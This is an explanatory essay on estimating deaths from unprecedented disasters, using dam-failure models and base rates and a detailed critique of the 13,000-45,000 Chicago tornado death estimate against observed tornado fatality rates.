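# Estimating the severity of unprecedented catastrophes: modelled parameters and base rates

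## What does it mean to estimate the size of a disaster that has never happened?

Estimating the severity of an unprecedented catastrophe means putting a number on the harm that an event with no historical record would cause. Emergency planners need such numbers to decide how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, insurers to set premiums, and regulators to decide how large a flood a dam must withstand.

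For example, the British government's National Risk Register, its public list of the emergencies it plans for, includes "Disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of such a pandemic within five years at 5–25%. It assumes that half the population falls ill, but says the true share could be higher or lower depending on the pathogen. The half comes from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. It is therefore neither a forecast of the typical pandemic nor an upper limit on how bad one could be.

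Analysts mostly estimate the size of an unprecedented disaster in one of two ways. They can build a parameter chain, a model that multiplies assumed or measured quantities, such as the number of people in a danger zone and the share of them who die. They can also extrapolate from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind and size have occurred in the historical record. A parameter chain produced the disputed estimate that a single tornado in Chicago could kill 13,000 to 45,000 people.

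### Frequency and severity

Imagine an earthfill dam, finished in 1965, with a town below it. The dam has never broken, but if it did, the water would reach the homes of 10,000 people. The number of people who would die is called the conditional severity, because the estimate takes the failure as given. How often a dam like this fails is a separate question, called frequency.

Suppose the engineers expect the dam to fail once in 2,000 years and a failure to kill 200 people. They may be right about one number and badly wrong about the other. The failure rate might be correct, but the dam could give way at three in the morning and kill 2,000. Or 200 deaths might be a fair estimate, but water seeping through the foundations has raised the yearly chance of failure to one in 50. Evidence about one number is little help in estimating the other. Sixty years without a failure is evidence about the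 frequency, but the death toll remains as uncertain as before. After a failure, we would have an actual death toll, but we still wouldn't know whether the dam had been poor all along or was a good one that failed through bad luck.

Real planners also have to estimate likelihood and severity separately. Britain has had no catastrophic dam failure since 1925, according to the Cabinet Office's *Reservoir/dam collapse*, an entry in an earlier edition of the register. The entry nonetheless has one score for likelihood and another for impact, each with its own error bar. As a rough calculation, if the chance of a catastrophic failure were 3% every year, the probability of a century without one would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The record is therefore decent evidence against a yearly chance much above 3%, but it contains no information about how many people a failure would kill. To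 estimate that, planners assume a sudden collapse, little or no warning, and no time to evacuate.

### The parameter chain

For a dam, the chain can be as short as two links. The first is the population at risk, which is the exposure, or the number of people the hazard reaches. The second is the fatality rate, or deaths divided by the people exposed. Multiplying the two gives the number of deaths. *RCEM* (2015), the guidelines of the Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal agency that runs dams across the western states, uses this formula. For the invented town, 10,000 people at risk and a fatality rate of 0.02 give the engineers' 200 deaths.

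Exposure is usually the easier part to estimate, since an analyst can map the flood and count the homes inside it. The Environment Agency's *Evidence Base for the Reservoir Safety Research Strategy* (2026) counts about 2.6 million people in England and Wales who live and work where a reservoir failure could flood them.

Fatality rates are harder to estimate. The Bureau of Reclamation takes its rates from more than 60 past floods and dam failures, which it plots against the depth of the water multiplied by its speed. In most cases where people had little or no warning, at least 1% of them died. But at a severity of 50 square feet per second (water five feet deep moving at ten feet per second, for instance), the outer limits around these cases span more than four orders of magnitude. In a town of 10,000, four orders of magnitude is the difference between one death and everyone dying. The agency's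 engineers drew those limits by eye, and they do not expect the uncertainty for any one dam to fill the whole span. They ask the analyst to compare the dam with the past cases, choose a narrower range and justify it.

A difference in who counts as "exposed" can also change the estimate without anyone noticing. The Bureau of Reclamation divides deaths by everyone who was in the flood zone before any evacuation. The US Army Corps of Engineers simulates the evacuation first and applies its rates only to the people who remain. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 townspeople get out and 200 of the other 2,000 drown. The fatality rate is 2% by the Bureau's definition and 10% by the Corps's. An analyst who applied the 10% rate to all 10,000 people would predict 1,000 deaths instead of 200.

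A chain of this sort leaves out frequency and any harm that its builder did not include as a factor. The dam guidelines, for example, generally count direct deaths but not later deaths from the stress and complications of the disaster.

Given so much scatter, a single figure of 200 deaths implies more confidence than anyone has. The usual remedy is an uncertainty interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. An engineer might be 90% sure that the toll would lie between 50 and 1,500. Whether to believe the "90%" depends on the engineer's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. If the engineer is well calibrated, about nine in ten of their 90% intervals contain the true value. Checking this requires many estimates with known outcomes, and an unprecedented event provides at most one outcome, so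 any evidence of calibration has to come from estimates of more ordinary events.

### The base rate

Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, added up the years that American dams have stood and got 5,628,516 dam-years. They put the number of failures in that time at 2,694, including a 6% allowance for old failures that nobody recorded. That is 0.00048 failures per dam-year, or roughly one failure every 2,100 dam-years.

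That figure uses all American dams as its reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst takes a base rate. The invented dam also belongs to several narrower classes. Earthfill dams have failed at a rate of 0.00045 a year, dams between 50 and 100 years old at 0.00043, and dams built between 1950 and 1970 at only 0.00019. The same dam can therefore be expected to fail once in 2,100 years or once in 5,300, depending on which class the analyst chooses. A narrower class resembles the dam more closely but contains fewer failures to count. Its rate can also be distorted by differences in record-keeping. Dams built after 1990 have a rate of 0.00144, which Dupuis and colleagues attribute largely to more diligent reporting. They consider all their rates accurate only to an order of magnitude.

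The base rate of 0.00048 doesn't measure severity, so it can't show that a dam failure could kill thousands of people. It counts every uncontrolled release of water equally, whether or not anyone died, because the data on consequences were too patchy to use. To estimate deaths from the record, an analyst would also need the toll of each failure, and would then calculate what share killed more than, say, 200 people. Very few did. The deadliest in the United States was the 1889 failure of the South Fork Dam above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, which killed over 2,200 people, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO, 2020).

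Using a base rate also means assuming that the future will resemble the period of the count. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports that dam failures and emergency interventions to prevent them rose from an average of three a year in 1994–2003 to 76 a year in 2014–2023. These figures combine failures with interventions, so they don't show how much failures alone rose, and some of the rise may reflect better reporting. But the long-run rate is too low for today if dams are getting worse, and it was always too low if officials used to miss incidents.

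### Three senses of "unprecedented"

People can call a disaster unprecedented because it is new, because it is familiar but occurs in a new or unfamiliar context, or because it is of a familiar kind but larger than any on record. The first two senses match the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) definition of an emerging risk. Each kind of novelty makes a different part of the estimate less reliable.

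An unprecedented disaster can be a larger version of something already on record. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Lytton, British Columbia, where the temperature reached 49.6 °C in 2021 and beat a record from 1941 by 5.2 °C. Events like this lie in the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers rare, very large events. An analyst working from base rates fits a curve to the recorded events and extends it past the largest of them. Kelder and colleagues warn that with only a few decades of data, this method can systematically underestimate the extremes and even make a possible event look impossible. They give the example of Oxford, where September 1774 had about 15% more rain than any other month in over 250 years of measurements. An observer who had started in 1800 would have no sign that such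 a wet month could occur.

Parameter chains are also hard to apply to very large disasters, because their factors come from smaller events. *Engineering Guidelines* (2020), from the US energy regulator FERC, points out that dams under 50 feet high dominate the record behind dam-failure fatality rates. The Bureau of Reclamation says that none of the cases in its 1999 collection had a very large population below the dam. Thirty minutes' warning may be enough to empty a small town, but a large city may need many hours, so a fatality rate from small towns may not apply to a large city.

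When a known hazard strikes a new place, there is no local record, so the analyst has to use data from elsewhere. Researchers have taken the heavy rain that fell on central Europe in 2021, for instance, and calculated what it would have done over different parts of the Netherlands. Kelder and colleagues note that this method assumes the same storm could occur there, which is hardest to justify near mountains or complicated coastlines. In a parameter chain, the analyst can count the exposure locally but still has to take the fatality rate from a place with different buildings and warning systems. Similar problems arise when a known hazard comes in an unusual season. Floods in Nepal in October 2021 came outside the usual monsoon, when warning systems were not prepared for them, and killed more than 120 people.

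A new kind of hazard has no clear reference class. IRGC's *A characterisation of emerging risks* gives the examples of nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where the main difficulty is lack of experience with the consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar lack of historical data on AI. An analyst can still write down a chain, but has to assume many of the factors and may not know which ones belong in it.

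Even when a disaster is unprecedented, past events can usually inform part of the estimate. Suppose an intruder took over the invented dam's control software and opened its gates, and no such attack had ever happened before. There would be no base rate for the attack, but fatality rates from past floods would apply to the resulting flood as well or as badly as to any other of the same depth and speed. Similarly, Disease X is an unknown pathogen, but pandemics have a long history.

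### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard way to combine these pieces. It defines a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each scenario *s* forms a triplet with its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the set of all these triplets, R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}. The nuclear power industry and its US regulator have made particular use of this definition, according to the National Research Council's *Appendix I* (2014).

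For the invented dam, the engineers' single line of "once in 2,000 years, 200 deaths" might become three:

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial breach, most people evacuated | 0.00040 | 5 | 0.00050 |
| Full breach by day, some warning | 0.00008 | 200 | 0.00010 |
| Full breach at night, no warning | 0.00002 | 2,000 | 0.00002 |

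Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They object to defining risk as probability *times* consequence, and prefer probability *and* consequence. Multiplication would make a one-in-2,000 chance of 200 deaths equal to a one-in-ten chance of a single death, since both average 0.1 deaths a year. An average also hides the differences between scenarios. The average failure in the table kills 116 people, but none of the three scenarios has that toll. The night-time breach accounts for only one failure in 25 but more than two-thirds of the expected deaths, so an analyst who left it out as too unlikely would miss most of them.

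The dam has never failed, so the probabilities in such a table cannot be observed frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick define a frequency as the result of repeated trials, even if only imagined ones, and a probability as a measure of a state of knowledge. They set the scale for probability with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, where a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing number 632 or lower. An engineer can combine the two ideas by being 90% confident that failures killing 200 or more people happen no more than once in 5,000 years, which puts an uncertainty interval around the frequency. If the damage is uncertain too, it gets its own probability distribution.

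Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear accidents, had complained that any list of scenarios is finite while the number of possible scenarios is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding a row, "other", for everything that nobody has thought of. They treat the fact that nothing in this row has happened yet as evidence, and use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to estimate the row's frequency. This works well for the likelihood column but helps much less with the damage column. Sixty years without an unlisted kind of failure at the invented dam would suggest that such failures are rare, but would be equally compatible with a toll of five or of 5,000.

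## How did a model arrive at 13,000 to 45,000 tornado deaths in Chicago?

The deadliest tornado in American history, the Tri-State tornado of 1925, killed 695 people. Wurman, Alexander and colleagues (2007), in *Low-Level Winds in Tornadoes and Potential Catastrophic Tornado Impacts in Urban Areas*, estimated that one large tornado crossing Chicago could kill 13,000 to 45,000. That range is conditional on such a tornado striking, and they did not estimate how often one would. Masters (2007), in *Big Wind in the Windy City*, guessed that a tornado able to kill thousands would hit some major US city once every few hundred years, or perhaps once every 1,000 years.

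Most tornadoes stay over thinly populated country, so the damage they do is a poor guide to what they could do in a city. An earlier study had laid the damage track of a 1999 Oklahoma tornado over Dallas–Fort Worth. Wurman and colleagues thought its estimate was probably much too low, because even a violent tornado leaves little damage to record when it crosses a field. They instead placed tornado winds over Chicago and used them to estimate which homes would fall and how many people would die in them. The table gives the parameter chain for the low end of the range, which came from a simulated copy of the tornado that struck Bridge Creek, Oklahoma, in 1999.

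| Link | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest wind | 135 m/s (302 mph) | Measured by radar, about 30 m up |
| Wind at the height of a house | Same as at 30 m | Assumed |
| Width of the swath above 76 m/s | 835 m | Modelled |
| Track | 35 km at constant strength | Assumed |
| Residents of low-rise homes in the swath | 126,000 | Measured by census, but assumed to be at home |
| Wind that destroys a house | 76 m/s (170 mph) | Modelled, from engineering tables |
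| Fatality rate in destroyed homes | 10% | Assumed |
| Deaths | 13,000 | Residents × fatality rate |

### The winds

The measurements came from Doppler on Wheels, a set of radars mounted on trucks that can park within a few kilometres of a tornado. On the evening of 3 May 1999 they recorded two tornadoes in Oklahoma. The one at Bridge Creek had the strongest winds anyone had measured in a tornado, 135 ± 5 m/s, around a core 350 m across. The other, near Mulhall, peaked at 110–115 m/s, but its core was up to 1,600 m across, the largest on record.

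No tornado on record had both the winds of the first and the size of the second. The researchers combined the two in a hypothetical "hybrid", which produced the figure of 45,000. They argued that either real tornado might have been stronger when no radar was measuring it, and that flying debris can make a radar underestimate the wind, especially in a small, intense tornado. Both points suggest that the true peak winds were higher than the measured ones, but neither is evidence that a tornado can have record winds and record width at once. Without the hybrid, the top of the range would be about 33,000, from the simulated Mulhall tornado.

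The radar measured winds about 30 m above the ground, but most houses are less than 10 m tall. To estimate the wind at house height, the researchers relied on a single encounter near Jayton, Texas, in 2005, when a tornado passed close to an armoured vehicle carrying a wind gauge. The wind at 3 m was 74–80% of the radar's measurement at 18 m. From this they inferred a drop of only about 10% between 18 m and 10 m, and used the 30 m winds unchanged. But the vehicle was outside the tornado's core, on flat ground with low scrub, and nobody had comparable measurements from a built-up area, where buildings might slow the wind more. When the researchers ran the hybrid with winds 15% weaker, the estimated deaths fell from 45,000 to 34,000. Later work gives some support to using the 30 m winds unchanged. *The strongest winds in tornadoes are very near the ground* (Kosiba and Wurman, 2023) contrasts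 tornadoes with nearly all other weather, in which winds are stronger higher up.

A single radar measures only motion toward or away from it, so the model fills in the rest of the wind field with a simplified, circular vortex. Let *V* be the strongest rotational wind and *R* its distance from the centre. At a greater distance *D* from the centre, the rotational wind is *V*(*R*/*D*)^0.6. Inside *R*, it falls steadily to zero at the centre. The tornado's forward speed adds to the wind on the right-hand side of the path and subtracts from it on the left.

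For Bridge Creek, *V* is 126 m/s, *R* is 175 m and the forward speed is 9 m/s. Solving 126 × (175/*D*)^0.6 + 9 = 76 shows that winds above 76 m/s reach about 500 m to the right of the centre. Subtracting the 9 instead of adding it gives about 335 m to the left, for the total width of 835 m in the table. The hybrid's swath is nearly four times as wide, at 3,270 m, mostly because its *R* is 700 m. If the winds stay the same, doubling *R* doubles the width of the swath, so any error in the measured size of the core directly affects the estimated number of homes destroyed.

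### The people in the path

The simulated tornadoes cross Chicago from southwest to northeast on a 35 km track, which is not especially long. Speheger, Doswell and Stumpf (2002), in *The Tornadoes of 3 May 1999*, put the Bridge Creek tornado's path at 37 miles (60 km) and the Mulhall tornado's at 39 miles (63 km). The assumption that the tornado stays at full strength is less cautious. Wurman and colleagues applied each tornado's wind profile at its measured peak to the whole track, whereas the real Bridge Creek tornado narrowed considerably before it reached the suburb of Moore.

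They then laid the swaths over US census blocks and added up the residents, in effect counting half the people in any block that a swath only partly covered. This adjustment applied to about a tenth of the blocks for the widest swaths and all of them for the narrowest. In Chicago's low-rise districts, the Bridge Creek swath covers 23 km² with 126,000 residents, or about 5,500 people per square kilometre. The real tornado mostly crossed land with fewer than 4,000 people per square kilometre, much of it rural.

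Counting residents assumes that everyone is at home. The paper notes that the risk depends on the time of day and the day of the week, but its calculation has no factor for either.

### The damage

The modellers used the Enhanced Fujita scale, which matches wind speeds to degrees of damage for different types of building, to decide which homes would fall. Above 76 m/s, a one- or two-family house is a total loss and a three-storey apartment building loses its top two floors. Satellite images showed that most homes on the track were of these two types. Between 59 and 76 m/s, houses lose much of their roofs and some outer walls. The modellers assumed that nobody would die in these partly damaged homes, although 253,000 people live in that band of the hybrid's low-rise swath. For high-rise buildings, they set the threshold at 102 m/s and the fatality rate at 1%, which adds at most about 1,200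 deaths to any simulation.

Wurman and Alexander (2005) had already checked the link between wind and damage using a tornado that wrecked Spencer, South Dakota, in 1998 while one of the radars stood less than 4 km away. In *The 30 May 1998 Spencer, South Dakota, Storm. Part II*, they fitted the same kind of circular vortex to the radar data and compared its winds with the damage to each building. The winds usually implied worse damage than the surveys showed, and over a wider area. One well-built frame house was exposed to winds of about 72 m/s and appeared to suffer only minor damage to its roof and siding. According to the tables used in the Chicago study, it should have lost large sections of roof and some of its upper walls.

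Wurman and Alexander suspected that flying debris had made the core look wider on radar than it was, or that the tornado tapered near the ground. If either happened at Bridge Creek and Mulhall, the Chicago swaths are too wide. The tables matched the damage better elsewhere in Spencer, where houses were destroyed at a spot with calculated winds of 80–90 m/s. The choice of table also matters, because the worst category of damage starts at 261 mph on the original Fujita scale and at 200 mph on the enhanced one, as Wurman and Kosiba (2014) pointed out.

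### The 10% fatality rate

The fatality rate is the least supported step in the model. No study had linked building damage to occupants' chance of dying, so the paper "crudely" estimated that 10% of residents in totally destroyed homes would die if they had little warning. Masters noted that the paper had considered death rates from only two storms, Bridge Creek and Spencer.

The Bridge Creek tornado killed between 1% and 3% of people in the areas it hit hardest. Wurman and colleagues thought this rate unusually low, because the tornado formed well outside Oklahoma City, which gave residents a long warning, and because people there probably know more about tornadoes than Chicagoans do. But the rate may be too high for Chicago in another respect, because the simulated tornadoes mainly hit houses and apartment buildings. Brooks and Doswell (2001), in *A Brief History of Deaths from Tornadoes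 in the United States*, report that 11 of the 36 Bridge Creek victims died in mobile homes, where the national death rate is about 20 times that in permanent homes. *Oklahoma tornado deaths*, the National Severe Storms Laboratory's list of that day's victims, shows that some people died outside homes, under highway overpasses and at a trucking company.

In Spencer, six people died in the most damaged part of town, about 6% of its residents. One death more or less would have changed the rate by a percentage point. According to Wurman and colleagues, all six died in one building for the elderly. Edwards, in *Observations and Damage Analysis of The Spencer SD Tornado*, places them "in and adjacent to" a two-storey apartment complex. The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* (1998) gives their ages as 62 to 93. The formal warning came only six minutes before the tornado, and the town's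 siren failed, apparently because the storm had cut the power. Even so, nobody died elsewhere in Spencer, and some people survived in the basements of houses the tornado had completely destroyed.

The Chicago study also gives a rate of 20% for Spencer, measured in deaths per destroyed building rather than per person. It divides the six deaths by the number of buildings with F3 or F4 damage on the original Fujita scale, which was fewer than 30. The National Weather Service reports that the tornado destroyed most of the town's 190 buildings, which would put the rate at about 6% or less. By the same measure, Bridge Creek had 36 deaths for more than 1,500 destroyed homes, or about 2.4%.

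The assumed 10% is therefore higher than the share of residents who died in either storm. Lack of warning explains some of the gap with Bridge Creek, but it is a weaker reason to go above Spencer's 6%, because Spencer had only six minutes of warning, less than the usual ten or so. Some Spencer residents did know there were tornadoes to the west, however, which may have saved lives.

### The totals

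Multiplying the low-rise residents by the fatality rate gives the death tolls. The last column shows what happens if the rate is 1%.

| Simulated tornado | Low-rise area above 76 m/s | Residents | Deaths at 10% | Deaths at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, moderately intense | 3 km² | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| Bridge Creek | 23 km² | 126,000 | 12,600 | 1,260 |
| Mulhall | 61 km² | 328,000 | 32,800 | 3,280 |
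| Hybrid with winds 15% weaker | 63 km² | 337,000 | 33,700 | 3,370 |
| Hybrid | 84 km² | 446,000 | 44,600 | 4,460 |
| Hybrid on the worst track | 84 km² | 630,000 | 63,000 | 6,300 |

The low end of the range, 13,000 deaths, is for the Bridge Creek tornado, and the high end, 45,000, is for the hybrid. Both figures use a fatality rate of 10%. The range is not an uncertainty interval, and it does not account for uncertainty in the fatality rate.

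Other ranges from the same calculation have been published. The abstract of *Low-Level Winds in Tornadoes* gives 4,500 to 45,000, which matches the hybrid alone at fatality rates of 1% and 10%. A critique, *Comments on 'Low-Level Winds in Tornadoes and Potential Catastrophic Tornado Impacts'*, quotes 13,000 to 63,000, which includes the worst track. The toll for a single tornado also depends on who is counted as exposed. When Wurman and colleagues compared Chicago with other cities, they applied the 10% rate to everyone in winds above 76 m/s, including people in high-rises, which raised the estimated deaths from the Mulhall tornado in Chicago from 33,000 to 43,800.

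### The authors' checks

Wurman and colleagues tested the effect of the track by shifting the hybrid's path in steps of 3 km. The six alternative tracks gave 28,000 to 40,000 deaths in low-rise homes, compared with 45,000 on the original track. A track from north-northwest to south-southeast, a more unusual direction, ran through the length of the densest housing and gave 63,000 deaths, slightly more than double the lowest toll.

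The fatality rate matters far more. The authors considered a 1% rate plausible if people had a long warning or better shelter, which would reduce their estimate to 1,300–4,500 deaths. Even 1,300 deaths would be nearly twice the toll of the Tri-State tornado. Their conclusion that a tornado could kill more than a thousand people in Chicago therefore doesn't depend on the 10% fatality rate, though it still depends on the number of people exposed.

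They also sent the simulated Bridge Creek tornado through the most densely populated parts of Oklahoma City, where it exposed 33,000 people to winds above 76 m/s. If 10% of them died, the toll would be 3,300. The real tornado killed 36 people in the same metropolitan area, about one-ninetieth as many. They give three reasons for the difference: the simulated tornado crossed more dense housing, the real one narrowed before it reached Moore, and a smaller share of the people in the real one's path died, possibly because of the long warning.

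A rough calculation shows how much exposure and the fatality rate each contribute to the gap. If the real fatality rate was 3%, 36 deaths imply about 1,200 people exposed, so the simulation would have overstated exposure by a factor of 28 and the fatality rate by a factor of only about three. If the real rate was 1%, about 3,600 people were exposed, and the simulation would have overstated exposure by a factor of nine and the fatality rate by a factor of ten. In both cases, a lower fatality rate explains only part of the gap.

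Some of the extra exposure was deliberate, since the authors chose a more populated route than the real tornado took. The rest could come from errors in the model, such as the assumption that a tornado keeps its full width along its whole track. Separating the two would require a backtest, in which the simulated tornado follows the real one's path and the results are compared with what happened.

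## Does the record of real tornadoes support that estimate?

Past tornadoes make a death toll in the thousands more plausible than one in the tens of thousands. Most killed a smaller share of the people in their path than the Chicago model assumes. At the death rates of real tornadoes, the simulated Bridge Creek tornado would kill between about 400 and 8,000 people in Chicago instead of 13,000, and the hybrid would kill between about 1,500 and 29,000 instead of 45,000. The simulated tornadoes may also be too wide.

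### The 2008 comments

The first challenge came in January 2008 from three tornado researchers, Harold Brooks, Charles Doswell and Daniel Sutter. In *Comments on 'Low-Level Winds in Tornadoes and Potential Catastrophic Tornado Impacts'*, they pointed out that no American tornado had killed more than 695 people, and that none had killed more than 100 since 1953. They agreed that urban growth and sprawl had raised the threat of a very deadly tornado, and that planners need an estimate of what one would do. But they feared that emergency managers faced with such enormous numbers would feel overwhelmed and make no plans. That would be an objection to publishing the estimate even if it were right.

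The comparison with past tolls is hard to interpret. The Tri-State tornado struck in 1925, before the United States had public tornado forecasts. Brooks and Doswell found that the annual death rate from tornadoes fell from about 1.8 per million Americans in 1925 to 0.12 per million by 2000. At the 1925 rate, about 500 people would have died in 2000 instead of 40. So the same tornado would probably kill fewer people today on the same path. But that path was largely rural, so the toll is a poor guide to what would happen in a city.

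The critics' better evidence came from the fatality rates of two tornadoes, the 1998 tornado in Birmingham, Alabama, and the real Bridge Creek tornado of 1999. *Exploring Survival Statistics During Violent Tornadoes* (2013), a blog post that reviews the dispute, explains their method. Where its damage was worst, the 1999 tornado destroyed 334 homes and killed 17 people. At an average of 2.7 people per home, about 900 people lived there, so 1.9% died. The critics' other rates went as low as 0.1%, depending on which levels of building damage they included.

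According to Masters (2008), in *Atlanta tornado one the most damaging on record*, the critics thought the estimated tolls were about 100 times too high. For example, 150 deaths in Atlanta would be more reasonable than the 14,900 estimated by Wurman and colleagues. The assumed death rate of 10% is also 100 times the critics' lowest rate of 0.1%. But the 10% applies to people in totally destroyed homes, while the 0.1% presumably includes many people whose homes had lighter damage. For the worst-hit homes alone, the assumed rate is only about five times the critics' 1.9%.

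The critics also doubted that a tornado would have such a large area of violent winds along its whole track. Damage surveys partly support this doubt. In *Spatiotemporal Changes in Tornado Hazard Exposure*, Ashley, Strader and colleagues list the area that several real tornadoes damaged at each level of the Fujita scales, which run from 0 to 5. The Bridge Creek tornado did damage of level 4 or 5 to 6.4 km² along a 61 km path, or an average width of about 105 m. The corresponding swath in the simulation is 835 m wide along its whole length.

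However, damage surveys understate a tornado that crosses open country, as Wurman and colleagues had argued. The tornado that hit Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 is a fairer comparison because it crossed about 10 km of developed land. Two surveys of that stretch put the area of level 4 and 5 damage at 2.3 and 3.5 km², which gives average widths of about 230 and 355 m. The simulated swath is therefore roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as wide as Joplin's.

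The largest simulated tornadoes are harder to defend. Three of the five are 6.6 to 8.8 km wide, counting all winds above 43 m/s (96 mph), whereas the widest tornadoes on record measured 4.2 to 4.4 km. Ashley and colleagues consider such widths improbable, especially over a city. The simulated Bridge Creek tornado is well within the record at 2.3 km by the same measure, so this objection weakens the top of the 13,000–45,000 range much more than the bottom.

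Blumenfeld raised a different problem in another 2008 comment. As *Exploring Survival Statistics During Violent Tornadoes* summarizes it, the chance of dying in a violent tornado varies with the time of day and with people's social and economic circumstances, so a sound estimate has to account for several variables. Applying a single rate to everyone, whether 10% or 1.9%, leaves out these differences.

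Wurman's group stood by its estimates. In a reply that Masters quotes, the researchers acknowledged that no tornado had killed as many people as they predicted. But they considered the record "too short to indicate the range of possible events" because violent tornadoes are rare and dense suburbs are fairly new. The critics conceded that a violent tornado could kill far more people than usual if it travelled along a packed freeway or hit a full stadium. Two months after their comment appeared, a tornado struck the Georgia Dome in Atlanta while 16,000 people were inside watching basketball. The tornado was an EF2, the third-lowest level on the enhanced scale, and nobody died. Masters thought both groups would agree that an EF5 could have killed thousands.

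### Joplin

From 1980 through 2010, no tornado in the United States killed more than 40 people. The foreword to Simmons and Sutter's *Deadly Season* (2012), a book co-written by one of the 2008 critics, recalls a feeling in those years that tornadoes would rarely kill scores of people again unless one hit a major outdoor venue. In 2011, tornadoes killed about 550 Americans, 161 of them in the EF5 tornado that hit Joplin on 22 May. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it the deadliest single tornado in 64 years of official records.

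Before the Joplin tornado killed 161 people, no tornado had killed more than 100 since 1953, so decades without such a toll offer little reassurance. Joplin's toll was only about one-eightieth of the lowest Chicago estimate, but Joplin is a much smaller city, so it is more useful to compare fatality rates.

The Joplin tornado is a closer match than the 1999 tornado to the Chicago scenario, which assumes a lack of warning. Joplin had been under tornado warnings for 20 to 30 minutes, but the tornado formed at the edge of the city, intensified quickly and was mostly hidden by rain. According to *Exploring Survival Statistics During Violent Tornadoes*, earlier warnings about places to the north had also kept most of the affected residents from taking shelter.

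The post applies the critics' method to Joplin. NIST's investigators found that 93 of the 161 deaths happened where winds reached EF4 or EF5 strength. In a separate survey of more than 7,000 damaged residences, 533 had EF4 or EF5 damage. At 2.7 people per home, about 1,440 people lived in those 533 homes, and 93 deaths would be 6.5% of them. That is more than three times the critics' highest rate and about two-thirds of the 10% that Wurman and colleagues assumed.

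The 6.5% is very rough and probably too high. The death count comes from a map of winds and the count of homes from a survey of damage, so someone who died in the zone of violent winds in a house with only EF3 damage would count among the dead but not among the people exposed. The same is true of anyone who died there in a car or a shop, because the calculation assumes everybody was in a detached house. NIST classed 2,063 structures as demolished, which corresponds to about EF3 or worse. If each had held 2.7 people, and all 161 victims had died inside them, the death rate would have been 2.9%.

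Other ways of counting give very different results. The death rate was 16.8% at the places with EF4 or EF5 winds where investigators knew how many people were present and how many died. But they had little information about places where everyone survived, so the sample heavily over-represents the deadliest buildings. NIST's report quotes an estimate that more than 20,000 people may have been in the area the tornado hit, which would put the death rate at no more than 0.8%.

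### Who counts as exposed

Fricker (2020), in *Evaluating tornado casualty rates in the United States*, didn't rely on a few famous disasters. The study includes all 2,201 tornadoes that injured or killed anyone in the contiguous United States from 1995 to 2016. Fricker drew each path as a straight strip, as wide as the tornado's greatest recorded width, and used census data to estimate how many people lived inside it. The total was about 1.13 million people, of whom 1,730 died, or 0.15%. The rate rises with the strength of the tornado:

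| Rating | Deaths as a share of people in the path |
|---|---|
| EF1 | 0.05% |
| EF2 | 0.07% |
| EF3 | 0.15% |
| EF4 | 0.21% |
| EF5 | 0.62% |

Fricker's 0.62% for EF5 tornadoes is consistent with the critics' 1.9% and the 6.5% at Joplin because it covers everyone in the path, while the other two rates cover only residents of the worst-hit homes. Most people in the path of an EF5 never experience EF5 winds. In one survey, EF4 and EF5 damage covered only about 15% of the tornado's full width over the developed part of Joplin.

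The EF5 rate also has weaknesses. It rests on 14 tornadoes and 68,782 people, less than a sixth of the number in the path of the simulated Bridge Creek tornado in Chicago. Leaving out tornadoes that hurt nobody makes the rates too high, while applying each tornado's greatest width to its whole path tends to make them too low. The exposure at Joplin also seems to be wrong. Fricker reports that 48% of the people in that tornado's path were injured or killed. With 20,000 people in the path, that would be 9,600 casualties, but the study counts only 3,298 for all 14 EF5 tornadoes. The method must have put far fewer people in Joplin's path. Correcting this would lower the EF5 fatality rate to about 0.5%, so the error affects Joplin's rate much more than the average.

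Even a careful estimate of the fatality rate depends on how wide the analyst assumes the tornado's path was. In *Deriving Population Exposure Fatality Rate Estimates for Tornado Outbreaks*, Cannon, Klockow and colleagues studied the tornadoes that killed 246 people in Alabama on 27 April 2011. They estimated that 94,677 people lived in the paths, which gives a fatality rate of 0.26%. They assigned each tornado a width based on its rating. When they treated the Tuscaloosa–Birmingham tornado as an EF5 instead of an EF4, its assumed width grew from 2 to 3 km and took in another 11,084 people, which lowered the fatality rate to 0.23% for the same number of deaths.

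Confusing deaths per building with deaths per person can cause a larger error. In an earlier post on the Chicago study, Masters looked at other tornadoes of the strongest class and suggested that 5% might be a more typical death rate than 10%. However, those rates are deaths per destroyed building. The 3% for Birmingham, for example, is 32 deaths divided by 1,000 buildings. At 2.7 people per building, 5% per building is about 1.9% per person, the same as the critics' highest rate.

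The rates Masters collected also vary widely. A tornado at Oakfield, Wisconsin, destroyed 66 buildings in 1996 and killed nobody. One at Jarrell, Texas, the next year destroyed 41 and killed about two people for every three buildings. That would be roughly a quarter of the residents, well above 10%. A rate as high as the Chicago model's is therefore possible, at least in a small area. Assuming that rate for more than 100,000 people is much harder to justify, because differences between neighbourhoods would tend to average out.

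### The Chicago toll at observed rates

Each of these rates can be applied to Chicago if it is multiplied by the number of people in the matching group. In Wurman and colleagues' simulation of the Bridge Creek tornado, 126,000 people live in low-rise homes that the winds would destroy, and 438,000 live in the whole swath where winds exceed 43 m/s. For the hybrid, the numbers are 446,000 and about 1.45 million.

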